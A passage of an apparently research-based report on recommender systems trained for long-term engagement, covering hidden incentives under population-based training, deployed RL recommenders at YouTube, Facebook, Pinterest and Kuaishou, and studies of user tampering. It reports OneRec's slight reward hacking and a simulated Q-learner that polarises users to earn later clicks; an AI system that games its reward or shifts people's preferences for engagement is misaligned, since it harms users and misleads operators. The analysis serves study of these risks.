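Real users are less passive than most of these simulated ones. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues gave 750 people a music player and told groups of them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those told it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly used listening time. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to steer the recommendations on the platforms they normally used. Some said they ignored things they liked, to avoid getting too much of the same.

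Some people try to steer other users' feeds as well. In a survey of 100 people reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had interacted with a post, or deliberately not interacted with it, for this reason.

Users can limit the drift in their opinions by consuming less of what a platform recommends. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who respond to drift in this way. Under certain conditions in the model, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting users' opinions.

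Users need foresight to push back. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, showed this with a model in which people decide deliberately whether to start watching something but impulsively how long to continue. Suppose someone watches a tempting video for 10 minutes on average, and a video they would value more for 4. An algorithm that maximises watch time will offer the tempting one unless they turn it down more than 60% of the time, because at 60% it averages 10 × 40% = 4 minutes, the same as the other video. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now, and the better recommendations come only later. Shirali proved that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm's recommendations, while the algorithm steers what less far-sighted users watch.

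How far ahead users need to look depends on the platform's design. In the model, they can look much less far ahead if the platform lets them show disinterest with an extra click. X's "not interested" button does roughly this.

### Creators and the supply of posts

In the original example, the bandit never showed teasers to casual users because the teasers earned only 0.3. But creators can foresee that they will gain from having hooked followers, and they can rework their teasers until the teasers earn more than 0.5. The bandit, which still has no foresight, then starts showing them to casual users, who become hooked.

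Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this route. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn "what travels", and over time the supply of posts changes for everyone. He thinks this could explain how experiments can find mixed effects on individual users' beliefs even if ranking seriously damages the information available to all of them.

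This argument implies that experiments that give some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one miss part of ranking's effect, because both groups read posts from the same supply. If years of ranking have made those posts angrier, someone who switches to a chronological feed for three months still reads posts by people who learned to write for the ranker. The experiment measures the effect of the order of posts, but not ranking's effect on which posts exist.

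Kevin Munger, who studies social media and politics, goes further in his newsletter *Never Met a Science*. He writes that, in his model of supply and demand, audience feedback on producers is "by far the largest effect". In these pieces, neither he nor Clementson gives a measurement of how much ranking has changed the supply, and some of the change might have happened without ranking. Creators can also learn from likes and replies on a chronological feed, but a ranker shows popular posts to more people, which increases the reward for writing them.

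### Choosing between versions of the ranker

Companies often decide whether to change a ranker by running live experiments (A/B tests). These tests form an outer loop, a process that selects or tunes the ranker according to its results over time. The loop's effective foresight depends on how long the tests run.

With the original rewards, a company tests two fixed rules, "always useful" and "always teaser", on users who all start out casual. The table shows the total engagement per user.

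| Length of test | Always useful | Always teaser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 visit | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 visits | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 visits | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The useful version wins a one-visit test, but the teaser version is slightly ahead in a two-visit test and gets 50% more engagement over ten visits. Neither rule looks ahead, and the staff running the test don't need to know that teasers hook people. They only need to include the teaser version among the candidates and keep whichever version gets more engagement.

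### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer loop can make myopic learners act as if they had foresight. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses the platform or what those people want. The shift can also be good, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer and so changes the data it receives.

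They describe a learner's incentives with three terms:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

In the original example, a company that judges its ranker on total engagement creates an incentive to hook users. The bandit that can see who is hooked compares only immediate rewards, so the incentive is hidden from it. A Q-learner with γ = 0.9 has the incentive revealed to it, but might not pursue it with too little data.

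Krueger and colleagues also point out that hiding an incentive to change people doesn't create an incentive to leave them as they are. The bandit with the catchier teaser, for example, hooks users even though it isn't rewarded for that in itself.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments as unit tests for learning algorithms. In programming, a unit test is a small check of one part of a program. In each environment, the learner can do better by changing its own future data, and it passes if it does not change that data.

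In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number every time adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25. Ordinary training does not produce this strategy, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error at the current step, which pulls both predictions towards zero.

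The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting earns 1/2 more now and 1 less in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like showing the 0.3 teaser, because it gives up some reward now for more in the next round. Cooperating is worthwhile for a learner with γ above 1/2. The learners in the test have γ = 0, so they should defect, and a learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

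Krueger and colleagues used population-based training (PBT) for the outer loop. PBT trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. They ranked the learners by performance on the last step of the interval.

Without PBT, learners trained in the usual way almost always passed both tests. With PBT and a large population, they often failed, although each learner was still myopic and the reward hadn't changed. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance, and with shorter intervals, which give PBT more opportunities to copy that learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that switches to defecting earns 1/2 for one round and −1/2 from then on. Cooperators do better by earning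 a steady 0, so PBT tends to overwrite the defectors.

Some learners cooperated even with an interval of one step, when PBT's horizon is no longer than the learners' own. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a correlation between cooperation and reward was partly responsible. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to occur in rounds with higher rewards. They ran two more experiments to separate the effect of this correlation from that of a longer horizon.

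One experiment replaced PBT with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximise total reward over the whole interval. The learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon was enough by itself to cause failures.

The other experiment removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0 and a random move 10% of the time. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. It could not see its previous move, so it kept one average reward for cooperating and one for defecting. Defecting straight after cooperating earns a reward of 1/2, but continuing to defect earns −1/2 each time, which lowers the average for defecting until the two averages are about equal. The learner then mostly cooperates, with both averages near −0.07.

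So setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but the result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 learners mostly cooperated. The experimenters had given each learner an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and had started the game as if the previous move had been to cooperate. Without a start like this, the learner always ended up defecting.

### A toy news recommender

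Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks an article according to their interests. Seeing an article at the top always raises that user type's interest in similar ones. If users of that type like what they see at the top, they also visit more often.

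The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict. The experiment included 20 trials with population-based training (PBT) and 20 without, each with 20 learners. In the PBT trials, an outer loop copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site. To check whether the extra shift came from extra accuracy, the team compared equally accurate recommenders. PBT was associated with more shift only above 60% accuracy. Below that, recommenders trained with PBT caused less shift than the others, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

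This is close to Stuart Russell's claim about real platforms. But the simulation shows only that an outer loop can speed up such a process, because Krueger and colleagues built the shift in users' interests into the environment. Their results held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than users' interests did. The outer loop also selected for accuracy, which rises directly as users become more predictable. A company that selects for engagement would favour making people predictable only if that also made them more engaged.

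### Context swapping

The same paper proposes a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel copies of the environment, and each one moves to the next copy at every step. When a learner gives up reward to improve its surroundings, the next learner gets the benefit, so PBT is less likely to copy the first. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the failures almost to the level of learners trained without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

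In the news recommender, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies end up with different users. The best articles for one copy may then be wrong for another, and a learner that keeps moving between them has trouble learning what suits either.

A platform could do something similar by randomly assigning each visit, rather than each person, to a test group. With the original rewards, if 1% of visits get a teaser, nearly all users stay casual and the teaser loses, about 0.3 to 0.5. But with an even split, the test itself keeps half the users hooked, and the teaser wins, 0.55 to 0.45. Swapping removes the reward for investing in a user, but a test like this can still change users and then favour whatever suits the changed users.

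### How closely company experiments resemble this

A company that keeps each person in the same test group for several weeks and then ships the version with the most engagement is running an outer loop much like PBT. This loop can select for effects on users that no part of the ranker was trained to produce. But it is much less powerful than PBT in one respect, because each test between two versions gives only one yes-or-no result. A thousand such results are plenty for tuning the sixty or so weights of a value model like X's, but provide very little information for shaping the parameters of a large neural network. PBT copies whole networks many times during training. In the prisoner's dilemma test, Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 learners whose policies had only one parameter each.

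Company tests could therefore quite easily push a value model towards actions that bring people back. It is harder to see how they could teach a ranker detailed methods for influencing particular people. If the company regularly retrains the network from scratch, the network would also have to learn any such methods again each time, because only the settings carry over.

People also review the results, which has no equivalent in PBT. They can reject a version that wins for a bad reason, as X's staff did in effect when they changed the reply weight because of ragebait. They can also plan, and may test a version because they expect it to be habit-forming.

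Comparing the test group with the control group can also mislead. Both groups usually share one ranker, so what it learns from one can change what it shows the other. Lankireddy and colleagues found, in a version of their model with many users, that users affect one another's tastes in this way and that the heaviest users tend to have the most influence. If a change spreads from the test group to the control group, the difference between them understates its effect.

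Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report a case from a real short-video platform where the ranker's response to an intervention outlasted the intervention. To reduce late-night use, the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week, for a randomly chosen group of users but not for a control group. Late-night use in the first group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

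Luo and colleagues think the ranker had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The campaign made it show these users more, they watched, and the ranker went on recommending related videos afterwards. On this account, the users already had a taste for celebrity videos. Higher engagement could also mean that the campaign gave them a new taste, and it is hard to tell which from usage figures.

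Late-night use rose even though nobody at the platform was trying to increase it, and the ranker didn't need to plan to cause the rise. A company that judged the campaign only by engagement would have called it a success. Luo and colleagues, who followed users for two months, warn that standard A/B tests usually measure short-term responses and so miss the effects of the ranker adapting.

Longer tests can also benefit users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied whether poor ads on Google's search pages teach people to ignore ads. They gave groups of users different ads for a period and then gave everyone the same ones, so that any remaining difference in clicks reflected what people had learned. A short test would have favoured more ads, but bad ads made people less likely to click later, and Google halved the amount of advertising on its mobile search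 pages.

To avoid waiting for long tests, Hohnhold and colleagues also built a model that predicts long-term effects from measurements made in a short test. A company can use such predictions to choose between versions of a ranker. It can also include them in the ranker's reward, so that the ranker learns to favour items for their long-term effects.

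## Recommenders in use that are trained for long-term reward

Several large platforms have trained recommenders on a reward that includes later engagement, and have published results from live tests of these systems since at least 2018. In some systems the reward covers only the next few hours or the rest of a session, and in others it covers days, weeks or months.

### YouTube's policy-gradient recommender

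*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a system that YouTube was already running. It was one of many candidate generators that selected possible videos for the homepage and for the panel beside the video being watched. A separate model then ranked the candidates, so this system influenced but did not fully determine what people saw.

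Its algorithm, REINFORCE, is a policy-gradient method. Q-learning estimates the value of each item, while REINFORCE directly adjusts the probability of recommending it. Training works like this:

1. A neural network reads the user's history event by event and condenses it into a list of numbers, s, which represents the user's state.
2. The network compares s with a list of numbers for each of several million videos and gives each video a probability, π(a|s).
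3. For each past recommendation, the system adds up the rewards that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours, with later ones discounted. This total is R. A video that the user didn't click earns no immediate reward.
4. The system changes the network's parameters in the direction R × ∇ log π(a|s), which makes the video more likely in that state. The larger R is, the bigger the push.

Suppose two videos each hold viewers for 5 minutes, but people usually watch another 30 minutes that evening after the first and 10 after the second. A predictor of immediate watch time scores them equally. With minutes as the reward and no discounting, R is 35 for the first and 15 for the second, so REINFORCE gives more than twice as much weight to the update that favours the first.

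The log comes from older versions of the system and from YouTube's other recommenders, so it over-represents the videos they tended to show. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by π(a|s)/β(a|s), where π is the probability that the new policy would show the video and β is the probability that those other systems would have shown it. If they showed it 1% of the time and the new policy would show it 3% of the time, each record of it gets three times the weight. YouTube had no record of β, so the network has a second output that estimates it.

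In a simulation with ten items whose rewards ranged from 1 to 10, the old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new policy gave the best item a probability of only 4.5%, the same as the worst. The new policy learned to show the best item every time when the correction was applied.

That is the right answer for one slot, but YouTube shows a page of videos. The team therefore added another multiplier, K(1 − π)^(K−1), with K set to 16. The multiplier is close to 16 when a video's probability π is tiny, about 3.3 when it is 10%, and below 0.1 when it is 30%. Once a video is fairly sure to make the page, training stops raising its probability, which leaves room for others.

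YouTube tested the changes one after another on live traffic:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring at random and training on the results | +0.07% | Not given |
| Correcting for older policies | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting the correction for a page of videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% as a sign of greater enjoyment, but more videos in the same total time could also mean that people gave up on more of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding up the gains, because each new version became the baseline for the next test. Both versions in each test had the same 4–10 hour reward, so the tests couldn't measure what the longer horizon contributed, and the 0.85% is not a gain over a myopic recommender.

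### SlateQ and the value of a list

A second YouTube experiment did measure it. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to learn the long-term value of a slate, the list of videos on the homepage. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 videos from 100, too many to learn a value for each.

Their method, SlateQ, makes two assumptions. A user picks at most one video from a slate, and only the video they pick affects the reward and their next state. The value of slate A is then an average of the values of its videos, weighted by the chance that the user picks each one:

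Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value of video i once the user has clicked on it. The system now has to learn one value per video in each state, and an ordinary click predictor can supply the click probabilities.

Suppose a recommender has two slots to fill from three videos. The chance that a user picks a video in the slate is its appeal divided by the slate's total appeal plus 1. The 1 is the weight given to picking nothing, which has a value of zero.

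| Video | Appeal | Minutes watched now | Minutes in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| First lesson of a course | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| News report | 1 | 5 | 6 |

| Slate | Expected minutes now | Expected minutes in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Clip and lesson | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Clip and news | 3.25 | 4.0 |
| Lesson and news | 2.67 | 6.0 |

A myopic system shows the clip and the news. The best long-term slate leaves out the clip, even though people are most likely to click it, because the clip draws clicks away from the lesson. Ie and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best slate efficiently, but in the live test they used a quicker shortcut, which multiplies each video's appeal by its long-term value and picks the videos with the highest results. Here the shortcut picks the clip and the lesson, which is close to the best slate.

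To learn the long-term values, the system adds the immediate engagement from each video a user clicked to the discounted value of the slate at the user's next homepage visit. Visits can be minutes or days apart, so the discount depends on the time between them. The system stops counting after a number of days that the team did not disclose.

For three weeks, YouTube gave a small share of users this ranker, while the control group kept a highly tuned one that maximised immediate engagement. Both networks had the same structure and inputs. Users of the long-horizon version spent significantly more time engaged per session throughout the test. Ie and colleagues plotted the increase but gave no overall percentage. This is good evidence that a longer horizon increased engagement on a real homepage, though it provides little information about how users' interests changed.

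### Facebook's notifications

Facebook applied reinforcement learning to the much smaller choice of whether to send someone a notification. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's software for training such systems. Facebook had previously scored notifications with a weighted sum of predicted actions, much like a feed's value model. The new system used a deep Q-network, which is a neural network trained with Q-learning.

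The state describes the person and the notification, and the only actions are to send it or drop it. The reward counts later activity on Facebook and subtracts a penalty for each notification sent. The system sends a notification if the value of sending it exceeds the value of dropping it by a large enough margin.

This difference matters because some people would have opened the app anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending a notification to a frequent user is worth 20.1 and dropping it is worth 20.0, while sending one to an occasional user is worth 3 and dropping it is worth 2. Sending the notification then adds ten times as much value for the occasional user, even though the frequent user may be more likely to click.

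Gauci and colleagues reported a significant improvement in activity over the supervised system but gave no percentage. An automatic controller kept the ratio of sending to dropping close to the old system's, so the gain probably didn't come from sending more. The new system performed about as well as the old one at first, then better as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions.

A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages was trained on several weeks of data. It increased page managers' daily, weekly and monthly activity without lowering notification quality, which the earlier supervised models had failed to do.

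### Putting the future into the label

A recommender can take account of later rewards without reinforcement learning. A supervised model learns to predict whatever label its engineers attach to each past recommendation. If they change the label from "clicked" to "came back the next day", the model still makes one prediction per item, but it now predicts an outcome a day ahead.

Pinterest, where people save images called pins, has trained the recommender for its main feed on long-term reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the label for a pin is the discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow in the same session, with a set value for each kind of action. The ranker predicts this sum and adds it, with a weight, to its predictions of immediate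 actions. A value model can therefore take later actions into account even though its formula is still a weighted sum.

In tests lasting three to four weeks, labels that counted later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, time in the app by 0.10% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. In Pinterest's notifications, the same approach raised weekly active users by 0.11% compared with a model that predicted only immediate engagement.

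To choose these labels, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicted which occasional users would become regular ones, as about 4% did. Saving pins and exploring a topic in depth predicted this change, while people who skimmed many topics were less likely to make it once the team controlled for how much each person had seen. These are correlations, and people who were already about to become regulars may just have saved more.

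In one launch, the team penalised pins that people opened and closed within a second. The label was plausible and the feed's overall figures improved, but over a longer period less active users became less engaged and less likely to return. The team fixed the problem by lowering the threshold to half a second for those users.

Other labels cover a longer period. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested labels for whether Pinterest users returned to a pin within one day or within seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender built at Spotify that optimises listening over months for hundreds of millions of people, and reports substantial long-term gains in live tests. Waiting months for every label would make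 learning very slow, so Spotify's *Impatient Bandits* updates its estimates as partial feedback arrives.

These labels record what happened while an older recommender was choosing everything else. Maystre and colleagues describe their method as a single step of policy improvement, which means finding better choices for one component while the rest of the system stays the same. SlateQ's live test was also a single step. But a platform that retrains on the results of each improvement takes many such steps, and the example of casual and hooked users shows what can result.

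Suppose the platform starts by showing everyone useful items, with just enough random exploration to learn from. Each label is the sum of all later rewards, discounted at γ = 0.9.

| Training round | Casual: useful or teaser | Hooked: useful or teaser | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.00 or 4.71 | 4.90 or 5.21 | Teasers for hooked users only |
| Second | 5.00 or 7.50 | 4.90 or 8.00 | Teasers for everyone |

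Hooking a casual user increases long-term reward only from the second round, because by then the platform shows teasers to hooked users. In the first round, the old policy would follow the teaser with useful items.

### Why long horizons are difficult

Whether a user returns to an app is a noisy signal of any one video's effect. Suppose 90% of regular users come back the next day whatever they see, and one video raises this to 90.1%. To detect the difference reliably, the platform would have to show the video to about 1.4 million people and withhold it from another 1.4 million. Each user will also have seen many other videos that day, any of which could be the reason they returned.

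*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a recommender trained directly to improve retention at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The system learns to minimise the total time between a user's sessions, with no fixed end point. Cai adapted existing algorithms because the retention signal was uncertain, biased and slow to arrive. The system improved retention in live tests, and Kuaishou launched it fully.

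Old logs become harder to use as the horizon grows. In principle, REINFORCE's correction multiplies the ratio for the current recommendation by the ratios for all later ones. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each choice, a sequence of 10 choices gets a weight of about 58 and a sequence of 20 gets about 3,300, so a few sequences can dominate training.

Chen and colleagues kept only the first ratio and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. Dropping the other ratios also has a drawback, because R then reflects an evening in which older recommenders chose most of the videos.

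The number of possible actions makes both problems worse. For any given user state, YouTube has never shown most of its millions of videos, and a Q-learner can wrongly give a very high value to a video it has no data on in that state. Random exploration would provide the missing data, but Chen and colleagues ruled out choosing from the whole catalogue because it could produce inappropriate recommendations. They sampled only from videos the policy already rated highly.

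Reinforcement learners for games can play millions of rounds in a simulator, but nobody has an accurate simulator of YouTube's users. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a model of how music listeners respond and used it to plan, simulating the rest of a session before choosing a track. Simulating more futures led to higher predicted rewards. They tested this only on recorded data, and used the same kind of model to help judge the results.

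### Reinforcement learning without a longer horizon

The newest large systems use reinforcement learning in a way that is easily mistaken for planning ahead. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the usual sequence of retrieval and ranking with one network. Each video has a three-part code, and the network generates these codes much as a language model generates words. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in the main feeds of Kuaishou and its sister app, Kuaishou Lite.

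After learning to predict what people watch, OneRec goes through reinforcement learning. For a sample of 1% of users, it generates 512 videos each, and a reward model scores every video on how the user is likely to respond to it. Training then favours videos that score above that user's average:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

The score covers only the predicted response to one video, not any later state or visit. In this report's terms, OneRec applies a reinforcement learning algorithm to a contextual bandit problem. Matveev and colleagues similarly conclude that OneRec and another deployed system, OxygenREC, learn to agree with a reward model and do not optimise long-term reward.

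In a one-week test, OneRec raised time in the app by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, compared with the older multi-stage system. The gains were only 0.01% and 0.06% when OneRec didn't use the reward model again to choose among the videos it generated. Reinforcement learning on its own added 0.26% and 0.22% compared with OneRec without it. A measure of how much people used the apps over seven days also rose, by 0.05% and 0.08%, even though the reward didn't include whether people came back.

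One change to OneRec's training raised the reward model's predicted reward by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The team blamed slight "reward hacking", meaning that the recommender had learned to raise its score more than it improved the real outcome. OneRec also showed more videos from content farms, which repackage other people's clips, unless engineers filtered them out. Cutting the reward for these videos reduced their share of views by 9.59% while time in the app held steady.

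Kuaishou has continued this work. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to several objectives. *SaFRO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to video search and uses a simulator of next-day returns in its evaluation. *SWIM* (2026) uses data from whole sessions to choose among about 70 possible lists of videos at the last stage of the main feed. In a week-long test, it raised time in the app by 0.351%, or about 25 seconds a day for someone who spends two hours a day there.

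That gain may not come from a longer horizon, since *SWIM* replaced an existing method for judging lists. The gain is also not unusually large. *UniFormer* (2026), a new network architecture, raised time in the app by 0.10% on Kuaishou and 0.26% on Kuaishou Lite.

### What the platforms have disclosed

| System | Action | State | Reward | Horizon | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube REINFORCE, Chen and colleagues | Nominate videos | Summary of user's history | Clicks, watch time and similar | 4–10 hours | +0.85% watch time from one change; no myopic baseline |
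| YouTube SlateQ, Ie and colleagues | Choose and order a slate | User's features and history | Engagement | Up to N days, undisclosed | Significant gain over myopic ranker |
| Facebook notifications, Gauci and colleagues | Send or drop | Features of person and notification | Activity, minus a cost per notification | Weeks of data for page managers; otherwise not given | Significant gain over supervised system |
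| Spotify podcasts, Maystre and colleagues | Recommend a podcast | Summary of listener | Long-term listening | Months | Substantial gain over usual short-term approach |
| Kuaishou retention, Cai | Respond to each request for videos | User at that request | Less time between sessions | Many sessions | Significant gain in retention |
| Kuaishou, *OneRec Technical Report* | Generate a video's code | User's profile and history | Predicted response to that video | One video | +0.54% and +1.24% time in app over older system |
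| Pinterest feed, Wang and colleagues | Rank a pin | User's history | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | Rest of session | +0.36% sessions with a meaningful action |

Of these companies, Kuaishou and Pinterest provide the most recent evidence about main feeds. Pinterest's ranker accounts for engagement later in the session. Kuaishou has combined OneRec's reward for a single video with separate work on sessions and retention, but it is unclear how much of today's feed each part controls.

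YouTube's two papers show that it used a horizon of hours to nominate videos and tested a longer horizon on its homepage, but they are too old to show what it runs in 2026. Gauci and colleagues describe Facebook's use of the Horizon platform for notifications and say that other teams there were using or exploring it, but they don't describe a long-horizon ranker for the feed. The evidence from Spotify is about podcasts. For Netflix, Wang and colleagues cite work in a bandit setting on rewards that stand in for long-term satisfaction.

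Even the detailed papers leave out numbers that would help outsiders predict how a system treats its users. Chen and colleagues do not say how much each kind of activity counts towards YouTube's reward, and Ie and colleagues give neither the discount factor nor N. In the example of casual and hooked users, whether hooking a user was worthwhile depended on the discount factor alone.

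## Whether long-horizon recommenders learn to manipulate users

A recommender trained on later engagement can increase that engagement by finding better posts or by changing what the user wants. People who say that such a system manipulates its users may mean that it influences them, that it has an incentive to influence them, or that it has learned to influence them as a means to reward. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

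Influence is the easiest to show, but showing it requires a comparison. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as influencing someone if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The bandit that hooked casual users with a catchy teaser influenced them in this sense, although it had no foresight.

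A system has an incentive to change its users if doing so would raise its reward. Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives showed that a given learner may never act on such an incentive.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines user tampering as changing a user's opinions or preferences as a means to higher engagement later. Under its definition, a reinforcement learner exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations never changed users. In the original example of casual and hooked users, the Q-learner with γ = 0.9 meets this definition. It shows casual users teasers, but if teasers couldn't hook anyone, it would show them useful items, because those earn 0.5 and teasers earn 0.3.

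The definition doesn't quite capture "as a means", though, because it also covers a bandit that counts no future rewards. The bandit that couldn't observe who was hooked learned to show everyone teasers because its own teasers had hooked half the visitors in its data. If teasers had no lasting effect, it would have learned to show useful items, so its policy depends on its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans write about reinforcement learners, but a Q-learner with γ = 0 that also couldn't observe who was hooked would do the same. The planner with the catchy teaser doesn't fit the definition, since it would show that teaser anyway for its immediate reward.

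### Alice, Bob and the hidden path to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal influence diagram to locate the incentive, a tool that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) set out for this kind of analysis in *Agent Incentives*. The diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, its rewards, and anything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. An arrow into a decision shows what information is available for that decision.

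Everitt and colleagues proved that, in these diagrams, a system can have an incentive to change something as a means to reward exactly when arrows lead from a decision, through that thing, to a reward.

What goes into the diagram therefore matters, and Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students to show what a careless one omits. Alice and Bob have just joined a platform, and both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, the only ones they have seen. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So the diagram needs a node for the user's actual interests, which the platform never observes directly, and an arrow from each recommendation to that node, because what people read can change their interests.

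With the hidden interests included, two kinds of path lead from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation 1 → record after it → reward 1
- recommendation 1 → hidden interests → record after recommendation 2 → reward 2

Designers want the recommender to use the upper path, by showing people things they will click on. User tampering uses the lower path. A myopic recommender counts only reward 1, so the lower path drops out of its diagram. A very quick effect could bring it back. For example, if a headline makes someone angry and the anger produces the click, the user changes before the immediate reward.

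The diagram has no numbers, so it is the same for a platform whose posts barely affect anyone as for one whose posts change people greatly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives. The diagram shows that tampering could help the recommender meet its objective, but it takes a simulation or an experiment to find out whether it does.

### A Q-learner that polarises its users

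Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation with three news sources (left-wing, centrist and right-wing) and five users. These are each user's chances of clicking on a post from each source at the start:

| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
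| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 0.75. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users, while the centrist's chances of clicking don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which people who saw a lot of content from the other side often became more polarised.

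The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user and receives a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999. Its only inputs are six counts of how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. It uses ordinary Q-learning with a table of values rather than a neural network.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user it was serving. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't shift, it kept to posts that user liked. It followed the same pattern with four users who were not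 in its training.

The best evidence that the recommender had learned tampering as a strategy is that it did not send the centrist unpopular posts. A policy that sent them to everyone for some unrelated reason would have sent them to the centrist too.

It doesn't take much of an effect to make this strategy pay. For the strong-left user, one right-wing post costs 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. If it multiplies the chance of a click on left-wing posts by p, each of the 29 posts that follow gains 0.4(p − 1). Ignoring the slight discounting, the right-wing post is worthwhile if

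29 × 0.4(p − 1) > 0.3

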